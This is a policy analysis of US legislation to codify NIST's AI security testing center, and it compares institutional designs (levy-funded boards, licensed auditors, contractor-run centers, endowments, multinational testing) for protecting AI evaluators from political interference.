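Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, with three fellow Republicans and one Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The committee had approved a similar bill in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The 2024 bill aimed at American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, words the 2026 sponsors left out of their statement of purpose.

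The committee worked from a substitute text that Obernolte offered in place of the original. It would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The director's main duties would be to:

- test AI systems developed in the United States and in "foreign adversaries", and look for security flaws and foreign interference;
- set up a process for companies to volunteer their systems for tests of national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
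- evaluate and improve defenses against misuse, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and attempts to copy or tamper with a model;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and assess whether companies adopt them;
- compare American AI with that of adversaries.

This is close to what the center already does. The most useful addition is a right to take part in policymaking. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Guaranteed inclusion would have helped in the June dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff could still have ignored the director.

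The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would choose the director. The director would need relevant experience but not Senate approval, and would have no fixed term. The bill would deny the center any power to make or enforce rules, and the whole section would expire after five years.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the center's 2026 appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes that appropriation as "up to" $10 million, wording that normally limits what an agency may spend without obliging it to spend that much.

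Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources had said that such amendments were stopped before anyone formally offered them, but at least this one was offered. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill". According to FedScoop, the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported $100 million.

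Hiring rules, as well as money, would limit the center's growth. The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the 15-person cap.

The bill says the secretary "may" study whether to move the center out of NIST if the secretary thinks it appropriate, which is weaker than Transformer's description of the bill as calling for a study. The secretary would have to send Congress any study that was conducted. The study would consider only locations within the Commerce Department, although Transformer's sources say some lawmakers have talked about the Departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense).

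The committee adopted at least two more amendments by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the bill it sent to the House may differ in places from the substitute.

### The larger draft

On June 4, two weeks before he introduced the smaller bill, Obernolte released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million for the center, ten times its present appropriation and about a quarter more than UK AISI is due to receive each year. It would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license the private auditors that leading AI companies would have to hire.

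One argument for moving the center out of NIST is that NIST's director stands between the center and the secretary, so a separate office would have a better chance of being heard in a dispute like the one over Anthropic. An argument for leaving Commerce entirely is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with American products. Transformer adds that the Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

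But if the center left NIST, it would also lose the benefit of NIST's long reputation for neutral technical work and its established procedures for reviewing its scientists' publications. An office that answered directly to the secretary would be closer to the people who have interfered with the center. The secretary could still dismiss the director of a separate agency inside Commerce.

The draft's biggest political problem is a provision largely unrelated to the center, which would block many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats thought this provision too broad. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Evaluators might lose more than they gain from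 a better-funded federal center if the same act suspended state laws that create work for them, such as Illinois's audit requirement.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the full draft when Transformer wrote about it in the summer. Transformer judged that the dispute over state laws had left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The two representatives have since tried to pass parts of it separately. One part became a stand-alone bill on audits and transparency reports for the leading developers, which Baeza Garcia (2026) described in July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

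The smaller bill had broad support but had not received a vote by the full House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A bipartisan Senate bill would also write a center into law. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), it would extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts through 2035 and require audits by GAO and an inspector general, which the House text does not.

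Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse in January 2027, when the new Democratic majorities take over. The change in control improves the prospects for a larger budget and worsens them for a broad block on state laws, so the center's provisions have a better chance on their own than inside the Great American AI Act. Trump could still veto a bill. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said the center needs more resources, which suggests the White House could accept the modest version. Trump would be much less likely to accept a version that stopped the White House from dismissing the director or blocking reports, since his officials have reportedly done both.

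Sponsors of provisions that are hard to pass often try to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, lawmakers have used defense bills to limit what the executive branch may do, and the previous year's act contained several AI provisions. This year, senators reportedly sought to add a different AI measure, an antitrust exemption (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

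The House passed its defense bill in July (Johnson, *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). In early October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) urged the House and Senate to agree on a final text. The Senate's version was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the two in mid-October. It is not clear that either version mentions the center. If the final act leaves it out, the sponsors will probably have to start again in January.

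### The bill against the events of 2025 and 2026

The table applies the substitute text to what has actually happened to the center.

| Lever | What happened | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Burns lost the director's post within days | No |
| Leadership | Officials were reportedly asked to answer informally to a White House office | No, though a formal transfer out of NIST would need a new law |
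| Money | The appropriation stayed at $10 million while the work grew | No |
| Publication | Officials reportedly stopped most model assessments | No |
| Access | Companies test with the center only by choice | No |
| Legal existence | The commerce secretary renamed the center and dropped three tasks in a day | Partly; he could not drop duties listed in the law, but those three tasks are not on the list |

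Under the bill, the secretary would appoint the center's director and could also dismiss them, under the usual rule that the Supreme Court has applied since 1839. To remove a director, the White House would need the secretary's cooperation, which by most accounts it had in April. The bill would give the secretary three months to appoint the first director but set no deadline for replacing one, so NIST's director could still run the center part-time for months after a resignation.

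The director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This wording helps somewhat because it gives the decision to a specific person, whom an official would have to pressure to block a report. But the director would have no protection against being dismissed for refusing. An outsider would also struggle to get a court to order publication, because the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a 2004 case about public land management, that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action.

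The sponsors also dropped a requirement in the June 16 House draft that the director publish the center's standards, guidelines and best practices. Their substitute added a requirement that publications follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable. Neither version would have required the center to publish its assessments of models.

A separate clause could restrict publication further. The center could not publish information a company provided for testing unless the company consented, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. Some confidentiality is sensible, but the clause doesn't clearly separate a company's documents from the center's own findings about the company's model. A company could argue that results from testing an unreleased model depend on information it provided, so the center would need its permission to publish them. By contrast,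 the agreement governing METR's newer access to Anthropic lets the company remove only narrow categories of information set in advance.

The bill does require one report, which the secretary would have to send to two congressional committees every year. It would cover the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, as well as new AI abilities that could affect national security. A halt like the one in June could not lawfully stop this report, and the committees could ask about anything missing from it. However, the secretary would write it, so the same officials could decide how much detail it gave about American models.

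The bill would do even less about the White House's involvement, and would make some of it official. The center would have to consult the president's science adviser. The substitute would also require it to coordinate with him, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, when it defines which AI systems its main duties cover. The June 16 draft had left that definition to Commerce. Kratsios, the science adviser, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, have both taken a larger part in AI policy this year. Consulting other agencies about secret threats is reasonable, but officials who wanted fewer tests of American systems could try to narrow the definition.

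Congress would still have to appropriate the money the bill authorized. Even agencies with permanent legal status run on temporary funding when Congress misses its deadlines. In early December the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed extending stopgap funding from December 11 to March 19, 2027. It provided full-year funding only for Congress itself, military construction and veterans' programs, which would apparently leave Commerce on the stopgap. Agencies normally continue at the previous year's rate under a stopgap, so a new $20 million authorization would make no difference until Congress passed a full-year bill for Commerce.

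Even money Congress has appropriated is less secure than it used to be. In August 2025 Trump told Congress that he would withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The next month the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion of it frozen while a lawsuit continued.

### The Institute of Peace

Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 to study and help settle conflicts abroad. It used that year's defense bill, and the center's supporters might now take the same route. The institute had far stronger protection than the center would have. The law made it an independent nonprofit corporation with its own board. The president appointed most of the board's members with the Senate's approval, but he could remove them only for reasons such as a felony conviction or persistent neglect of their duties,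 or on the recommendation of most of the board or of majorities in several congressional committees.

In February 2025 Trump ordered the US Institute of Peace to shrink to the minimum the law required. On March 14 the White House dismissed ten board members by email. The remaining three, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, held their seats because of their government posts. They replaced the acting president. On March 17 staff from the administration's Department of Government Efficiency entered the headquarters with the help of police. The new leaders dismissed most of the employees by the end of the month and handed the building to another government agency.

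The institute's former leaders sued, and on May 19, 2025, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the takeover was unlawful and void. She found that the institute did not exercise the president's executive power, so Congress could limit his control over its board. The dismissed leaders briefly got the building back. On June 27 an appeals court suspended her ruling while the government appealed, reasoning that the institute did exercise substantial executive power by working in foreign countries. The administration retook control and repeated the dismissals. The appeal was still open in December 2025, when the State Department announced that the institute now bore Trump's name.

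The law gave the institute's leaders grounds to sue, and they won the first round. But the government controlled the staff and the building during most of the litigation. Such a delay would hurt an AI testing team even more, because its researchers could find jobs at AI companies within weeks and its results on current models would be out of date before an appeals court ruled.

The institute is an imperfect guide to the center's prospects because the administration wanted to close the institute, whereas Commerce has kept the center open and Kratsios wants it to have more money. A modest law helps an office more when its superiors want to control it than when they want to close it, because superiors who want control would probably follow most of the law.

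### Public broadcasting

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting had financial protection that the center lacks. Congress created it in 1967 as a private nonprofit to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. From the mid-1970s, Congress usually appropriated that money two years ahead, partly to keep politicians from quickly punishing a station for a program they disliked. By early 2025, Congress had already appropriated $535 million a year for the corporation for fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

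Trump began by trying to dismiss three of the corporation's five directors in April 2025. The corporation sued, arguing that it was not a government agency and that he had no power to remove them. In June Judge Randolph Moss declined to issue an early order in its favor, but the directors stayed in their seats, and on July 15 the Justice Department sued to force them out.

Congress made the dispute nearly irrelevant that same week by approving a presidential request to cancel about $1.1 billion, all of the corporation's advance funding. The Senate passed the measure 51 to 48 and the House 216 to 213. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate, but a 1974 law lets such requests pass with a simple majority. The corporation announced in August that it would wind down, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

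Two-year funding had worked for about half a century because no majority was willing to reverse it. It protected the corporation from delays and from a single committee quietly cutting its budget. The center would benefit from the same protection, because its appropriation is small enough that most members of Congress could miss a cut. But advance funding can't protect an office if the president and majorities in both chambers agree to take its money away.

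The corporation also faced much more political opposition than the center does. Republicans had accused public broadcasters of bias for decades, while the bill to write the center into law passed its committee unanimously.

### Removal protection and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could try to strengthen the House bill by allowing the center's director to be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect. Whether such rules are constitutional has been in dispute since March 2025, when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. A 1914 law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the commission's work was closer to that of a legislature or a court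 than to the president's.

Lower courts ordered the government to let Slaughter return, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep her out while it considered the case. The Court agreed to decide whether the 1914 rule is constitutional and whether judges may reinstate a dismissed official at all. At the December hearing, most of the conservative majority seemed ready to side with Trump.

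The center's position depends only partly on how the Court ruled. If it ruled for Trump, Congress has probably lost the power to protect the leaders of most commissions that enforce federal law from being fired. Keeping the 1935 precedent would help a commission with several members, but the bill would put one director in charge of the center.

In other cases, the Court has let Congress limit the dismissal of some lower-ranking officials. In 1886 it accepted limits on dismissing a naval engineer whom a department head had appointed, and in 1988 it accepted similar limits for a prosecutor investigating senior officials. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down protection from dismissal for the bureau's powerful single director but described an exception for lower officers with limited duties and no policymaking power. The center's director would fit that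 description unusually well, because the bill would forbid the center to regulate anyone. Unless the Slaughter opinion also covers lower officials, Congress can reasonably argue that it may protect the head of a small testing office.

That argument would weaken if Congress adopted the Great American AI Act's plan for the center. An official who licenses auditors decides who may work in an industry, which looks much more like executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between a director with authority over companies and one the White House can't easily dismiss.

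The second question in Slaughter's case, whether judges can reinstate officials, is just as important in practice. If they can't, a wrongly dismissed director could receive back pay but not get the job back. Removal protection would then make a dismissal more expensive and embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it.

### Why codification could still help

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that with the bill's budget the center could do work similar to what it does now, but "a little bit better, and a little bit more". That description is fair, and the benefit would come mostly from ordinary administration.

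Hiring would probably improve first. A researcher who leaves an AI company for the government accepts lower pay and the risk that the office will disappear or change its purpose. Higher salaries for 15 experts would narrow the pay gap, and 15 people would make a difference in an office as small as the center. Legal status would reduce the risk, at least for a few years.

Continuity matters most at a change of government. If the bill became law in mid-2027, it would stay in force until mid-2032, more than three years into the next president's term. An incoming commerce secretary who disliked the center could appoint a weak director and request little funding, but could not close the center or stop it from accepting models for biological and chemical weapons tests. The bill would also require the center to evaluate American systems, so officials could not limit its testing to Chinese ones.

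Legal duties also give people something to sue over. No law currently requires the center to exist. Under the bill, an employee who lost a job in an unlawful closure would have a much stronger claim. Suing would still be hard, because the bill creates no special right to sue, and the Supreme Court held in 1997 that individual members of Congress usually can't go to court just because the executive has ignored a law they voted for. Such a case can also be slow, as the one over the Institute of Peace shows. Still, an official who knows that a closure will lead to a lawsuit may choose a less drastic step.

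The bill would not even guarantee that the center uses its legal name. The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025 under a presidential order, although its legal name has not changed. The center could likewise keep using "super intelligence" on its website while having a different legal name.

### The case against fixing its duties now

The center is only three years old, and AI changes faster than Congress usually passes laws. A law written in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots and AI-generated images and done little about agents that attack a company's network on their own. The House bill handles this problem fairly well. It lets the center and other agencies define which systems it covers, lists risks only as examples, and allows the director to take any other action needed for the center's purposes. The five-year limit would also force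 Congress to reconsider the law.

A more serious objection is that Congress would be writing the administration's narrower mission into law. The bill's duties concern security, misuse and competition. They do not explicitly include testing whether a system might escape its developer's control, though a willing director could count that as a national security risk. The center's staff already do some work of this kind under similar language, and without a statute a later secretary could expand it by press release. If the bill became law, a director who wanted to make such testing a core duty might face arguments that Congress had deliberately left it out.

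Codification would also make some of the bill's restrictions harder to change. A secretary can renegotiate a confidentiality clause in a testing agreement, but only Congress could change the bill's confidentiality clause or its ban on using companies' information to regulate them. If a test found that a released model was dangerous, the center could tell the company and warn other agencies, but those agencies could not use the information the company had provided as grounds for regulating it.

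Another objection is that a law freezing the center's priorities would make it harder for a future elected government to change them, for example by restoring the work on discrimination or privacy. This is a good reason to keep the list of duties short, but the objection doesn't apply to protecting the publication of findings, because voters can judge a government's AI policy better when they can read the test results.

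The current bill would give the center modest protection, with modest drawbacks. The confidentiality clause is most worth changing before the bill becomes law, because it could give companies lasting influence over what the public learns, and no later administration could remove the clause on its own.

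## Which designs would best keep evaluators working?

The design with the best record so far is a public body that must publish by law and is funded by a compulsory levy on industry. The American example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Since 2025 it has survived an attempt to abolish it and has kept issuing reports, although it has lost most of its old board and nearly a tenth of its budget. Private auditors and foreign institutes would be harder for a single government to silence, but both depend heavily on AI companies. None of these designs keeps all five levers out of a hostile government's reach.

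### Auditors that AI companies hire

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private auditor that checks AI developers under a government license. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes how IVOs work in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets the safety results it wants, competing IVOs test whether AI systems achieve them, and companies choose whether to take part. Companies whose systems pass get a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

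Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026. It also promotes outside audits but doesn't plan to carry them out itself. It proposes graded levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief test with limited access from a deep investigation.

By September 2026, three states had passed laws on private AI audits, but none had combined mandatory audits with licensed auditors. The table compares these laws with the draft Great American AI Act.

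| Law or draft | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? | Who receives the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; applies from January 2028 | Yes, every year, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Nobody, but auditors must have expertise and avoid listed conflicts of interest | The public gets a summary and a redacted report; state officials get the report |
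| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | No | A state agency, under procedures due by January 2028 | No duty to publish audits |
| Virginia SB 384 | Signed in April 2026 | No | Nobody; the law only orders a study | Does not apply |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Yes, twice a year | The US center | The US center, and state attorneys general who ask |

The Illinois terms come from Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that no other American AI law required third-party audits. California's scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*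 (2026) directs a legislative commission to assess whether an IVO system would be feasible. Fathom (2026) reported that the act passed 84–14 and 40–0.

The Illinois audits will do a different job from METR or the US center. Auditors will check whether a developer has substantially followed the law and whether its internal controls work. A company that followed its own published plan could pass while selling a model that helps attackers. Under the draft federal act, auditors would also judge whether a developer's plan reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

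Auditors become dependent on the companies they audit, which choose and pay them. The California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, lets an IVO charge market rates to a company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Very few companies earn enough to fall under the Illinois audit rule, so an auditor may have few clients. If it has five that pay equally, losing one removes a fifth of its income.

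In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three fellow economists changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant had been choosing and paying its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

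An AI audit law could use the same method, but Illinois and the draft federal act tell each developer to hire its own auditor. A common pool might also bring in METR, which refuses money from AI companies and so could not accept an ordinary audit contract.

Licensing also makes auditors depend on the government. Under the draft act, the US center could revoke a license for serious failures of independence, obsolete methods or breaking the rules. These grounds are sensible, but a hostile director could interpret "obsolete methods" broadly. The director could also demand extra audits at any time, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A director could use these audits to burden a company the White House disliked. The draft would protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they audited, which would help small groups enter the market but remove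 one reason for auditors to be careful.

### A compulsory levy

American accounting has faced this problem. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a nonprofit corporation, the PCAOB, to inspect auditors (PCAOB, 2025).

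Public companies and broker-dealers must pay the board an annual fee, so it doesn't need an appropriation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, approves the fee and the budget the board drafts each year. The fee therefore shifts control of the board's funding from Congress to the SEC. The SEC cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the fee by 18.4%, to $306 million, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 over the year.

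The federal budget affects the board in other ways too. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) says that the White House budget office applies a 2011 law's automatic spending cuts to the board, although companies fund it. The board had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026. The money it held back in 2025 became available a year later, so the cut mostly delays spending. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 also delayed the SEC's comments on the board's budget.

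In 2025 House Republicans tried to close the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and give its work to the SEC. They put the plan into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority, and the House approved it on May 22 by 215 to 214. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, stopped the plan on June 19, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains that she ruled the plan changed policy rather than the budget, so it would need 60 votes. Congress could defund public broadcasting a month later with 51 votes because that money was an appropriation. The board's levy and legal basis made it harder to close.

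The SEC had easier ways to change the board. SEC chair Paul Atkins asked board chair Erica Williams to resign, and she left in July 2025, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. She had little legal ground to resist because the Supreme Court had struck down, in 2010, Congress's requirement that the SEC have good cause to dismiss board members. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the members. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn 2026) reported that, as of August 2026, the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

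The inspection reports continued because the law requires a public report on every inspection. The latest reports on the largest firms came out on August 13, 2026, more than four months later in the year than the previous set. In them, the board found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 and 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year.

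CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that such a sharp fall is implausible, because the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that the new board removed findings the staff had proposed, which firms may ask it to do before publication. He concedes that this is speculative, because the law keeps those challenges secret. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October report in which PCAOB staff found that audit quality had improved across a broad range of firms. That finding gives some support to the other explanation, but it came from the organization whose judgment is in doubt. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, which is a weakness of the design.

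Some large AI developers will soon pay a levy, because the New York and Illinois laws both charge them for the cost of administering the rules, according to Cooley. The draft federal act would let the US center charge auditors and large developers, in addition to authorizing $100 million a year. An AI levy would fall on far fewer companies than the PCAOB's levy does. If ten developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $10 million and have good reason to lobby whoever set the amount.

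### Centers that contractors run

US agencies also sponsor federally funded research and development centers, which universities, nonprofits or companies run for them under long contracts. The national laboratories that design nuclear weapons work this way. In 2014 NIST set up such a center for cybersecurity and hired MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, to run it, so NIST already knows how to create one.

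The arrangement would suit AI testing in several ways. The contractor can pay more than the civil service, which would ease the US center's hiring problem. It can handle secret government information and companies' confidential data, and the rules require it to avoid conflicts of interest. Federal purchasing rules have long limited each agreement to five years, after which the agency reviews the center and may renew the agreement.

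The contractor's board appoints the center's managers, so a minister can't simply dismiss them. But the agency still decides how much work to buy and can usually control what the center publishes. It can also put a program at risk without abolishing it, by letting the contract expire. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the world's main catalog of software vulnerabilities was about to expire, and the sponsoring agency, CISA, extended it at the last moment.

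JASON, a group of academic scientists who have advised the government on defense since 1960, has twice lost a sponsor and survived because another part of the government took over its funding. It is an advisory group rather than a research center, but MITRE managed its contract. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut ties after JASON refused to admit three members the agency had chosen. Another Pentagon office took over the funding within months. When the Pentagon declined to renew the contract in 2019, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency took over as sponsor. Both disputes were with particular officials, however, and an evaluator that had offended the White House would struggle to find any agency willing to fund it.

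### Endowments and donor caps

An endowment is a fund that a nonprofit invests so that it can live on the returns. An evaluator that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need $205 million to cover the $8.2 million that METR spent in 2024. That is a large sum for this field, but it is about half of 1% of the $37 billion a year that TNW estimates the AI companies' shareholders could give to charity.

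An endowment is expensive because most of the money stays invested. At 4% a year, the $36.6 million that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood would produce about $1.5 million annually, roughly half of what Redwood spent in 2024. A donor who expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come within a few years may reasonably prefer to spend the whole sum now. The evaluator would also depend on financial markets instead of a donor.

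A large endowment can help an institution resist a hostile government. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research grants. Harvard, which had an endowment of about $53 billion, sued, put $250 million of its own money into research and won the first ruling that September. Columbia, which had about $15 billion, settled in July for more than $220 million, so a board with a large endowment may still choose not to resist. Congress can also tax endowments, and in 2025 it raised the top rate on the richest universities' investment income from 1.4% to 8%.

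A donor cap, under which the evaluator takes no more than a fixed share of its income from any one source, is cheaper. Suppose, as before, that an evaluator spends $12 million a year and keeps $9 million in reserve. If its largest donor provides 25% of its income and leaves, the reserve covers the gap for three years, compared with eleven months if that donor provided 80%.

A cap on the share of income from any one donor limits total income when other donors are scarce. At 25%, the largest donor can give one dollar for every three from everyone else. If Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million of the $35 million that Redwood received from 2021 to 2023, a 25% cap would have cut its contribution to about $3.3 million and Redwood's total to about $13.3 million. A young group would do better to adopt a loose cap and tighten it over several years. The cap would also give little protection if all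 the donors had the same opinions or owned stock in the same company.

American tax law already discourages charities from relying on a few large donors. To keep its public charity status, a charity must usually show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, and gifts from one individual count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. Grants from other public charities generally count in full, so the rule does much less to discourage reliance on a large pooled fund.

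Consumer Reports shows how an evaluator can avoid depending on a few funders. Its publisher, Consumers Union, began testing products in 1936. It bought them in shops, took no advertising and relied mainly on subscriptions for income. The House Un-American Activities Committee listed it as a subversive organization until 1954, but it had no major donor or sponsoring agency for the committee to scare off. AI evaluators are unlikely to attract millions of subscribers, and they need to test more than the models sold to the public.

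### The same tests in several countries

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. The institutes' international network also runs joint tests, and if one member is banned from publishing, the ban doesn't bind the others. Members would be better protected if they also kept copies of one another's results.

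A US weather database is a better example of a copy continuing after the original stopped. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said it would stop updating its database of weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the scientist who had led the work and relaunched the database that October. This was possible because the method was well known and the losses were recorded elsewhere. To get the same protection, an institute would have to archive its test questions, settings and scoring rules as well as its conclusions.

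Some of that material would be dangerous to share, such as the exact instructions that got a model to help with a biological weapon. Institutes could deposit those parts in sealed form and publish a digital fingerprint of each full report. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the report later became public, anyone could check whether somebody had altered it.

Duplicate testing works only while every institute has access to the model, and the British institute lost access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026. Duplication would therefore protect existing results better than future testing. It would work best for open-weight models, which no government can easily withdraw. It also costs more, and small institutes might reasonably prefer to divide the work.

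### The designs compared

The first table shows who controls each lever. The row for a departmental office is based on the US center, the row for a codified office on the House bill that would write that center into law, and the row for a multi-year settlement on UK AISI.

| Design | Leadership | Money | Publication | Access | Legal existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental office | Department head, in practice also the White House | Legislature, every year | Department | Companies, by consent | Executive |
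| Codified office | Department head | Legislature, every year | Director, whom the department head can dismiss | Companies, by consent | Legislature |
| Multi-year settlement | Ministers | Government, with yearly approval by Parliament | Government | Companies, by consent | Prime minister |
| Licensed private auditor | Its own board | The companies it audits | Illinois: developers, by legal duty; draft federal act: the US center | Companies, by legal duty | Its own board, though the licensing office controls the license |
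| Levy-funded board | SEC | SEC, which sets a fee that companies must pay | The board, by legal duty | Audit firms, by legal duty | Congress |
| Contractor-run center | Contractor | Sponsoring agency | Usually the sponsoring agency | Companies, by consent | Sponsoring agency, through the contract |
| Endowed or donor-capped nonprofit | Its own board | Its investments, or many donors | Its own board, within confidentiality terms | Companies, by consent | Its own board; the IRS controls the tax exemption |
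| Institutes in several countries | Each government | Each government | Each government, for its own institute | The same few companies | Each government |

The second table shows what each design relies on and how it has fared under a hostile government.

| Design | Main dependence | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental office | Its superiors' goodwill | The US center stayed open but lost a director and stopped publishing most model assessments |
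| Codified office | Officials obeying the law before a court rules | The Institute of Peace won its first case but lost control of its staff and building |
| Multi-year settlement | The government keeping its own plan | Untested; British governments have supported their institute |
| Licensed private auditor | Paying clients and the licensing office | Untested; the Illinois audits begin in 2028 |
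| Levy-funded board | The regulator that sets the levy | The PCAOB survived and still publishes, with a new board and fewer findings |
| Contractor-run center | One contract | No close case; JASON, a similar advisory group, twice found another sponsor |
| Endowed or donor-capped nonprofit | Financial markets, or continued interest from many donors | Harvard resisted while Columbia settled; Consumers Union outlasted a congressional blacklist |
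| Institutes in several countries | Companies sharing models across borders | The British institute lost new American models for 17 days |

Legal duties make the biggest difference to access. Audit firms cannot refuse PCAOB inspections, whereas METR is independent of government but relies on invitations from companies. Illinois will also legally require audits, although companies will choose their own private auditors. An endowment would secure an evaluator's funding, but without access to models the evaluator would still know little about the newest ones.

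### An order to stop publishing

Suppose that a new government takes office in January and in March tells an evaluator to stop publishing assessments of AI models.

At a contractor-run center, the reports would probably stop within days, because the sponsoring agency could withhold the approval that the contract requires for publication. Testing would continue, so the public might not notice for months. The contractor could object in private, but if it published anyway, it would risk the contract and probably its other government work, which provides most of the income of an organization like MITRE.

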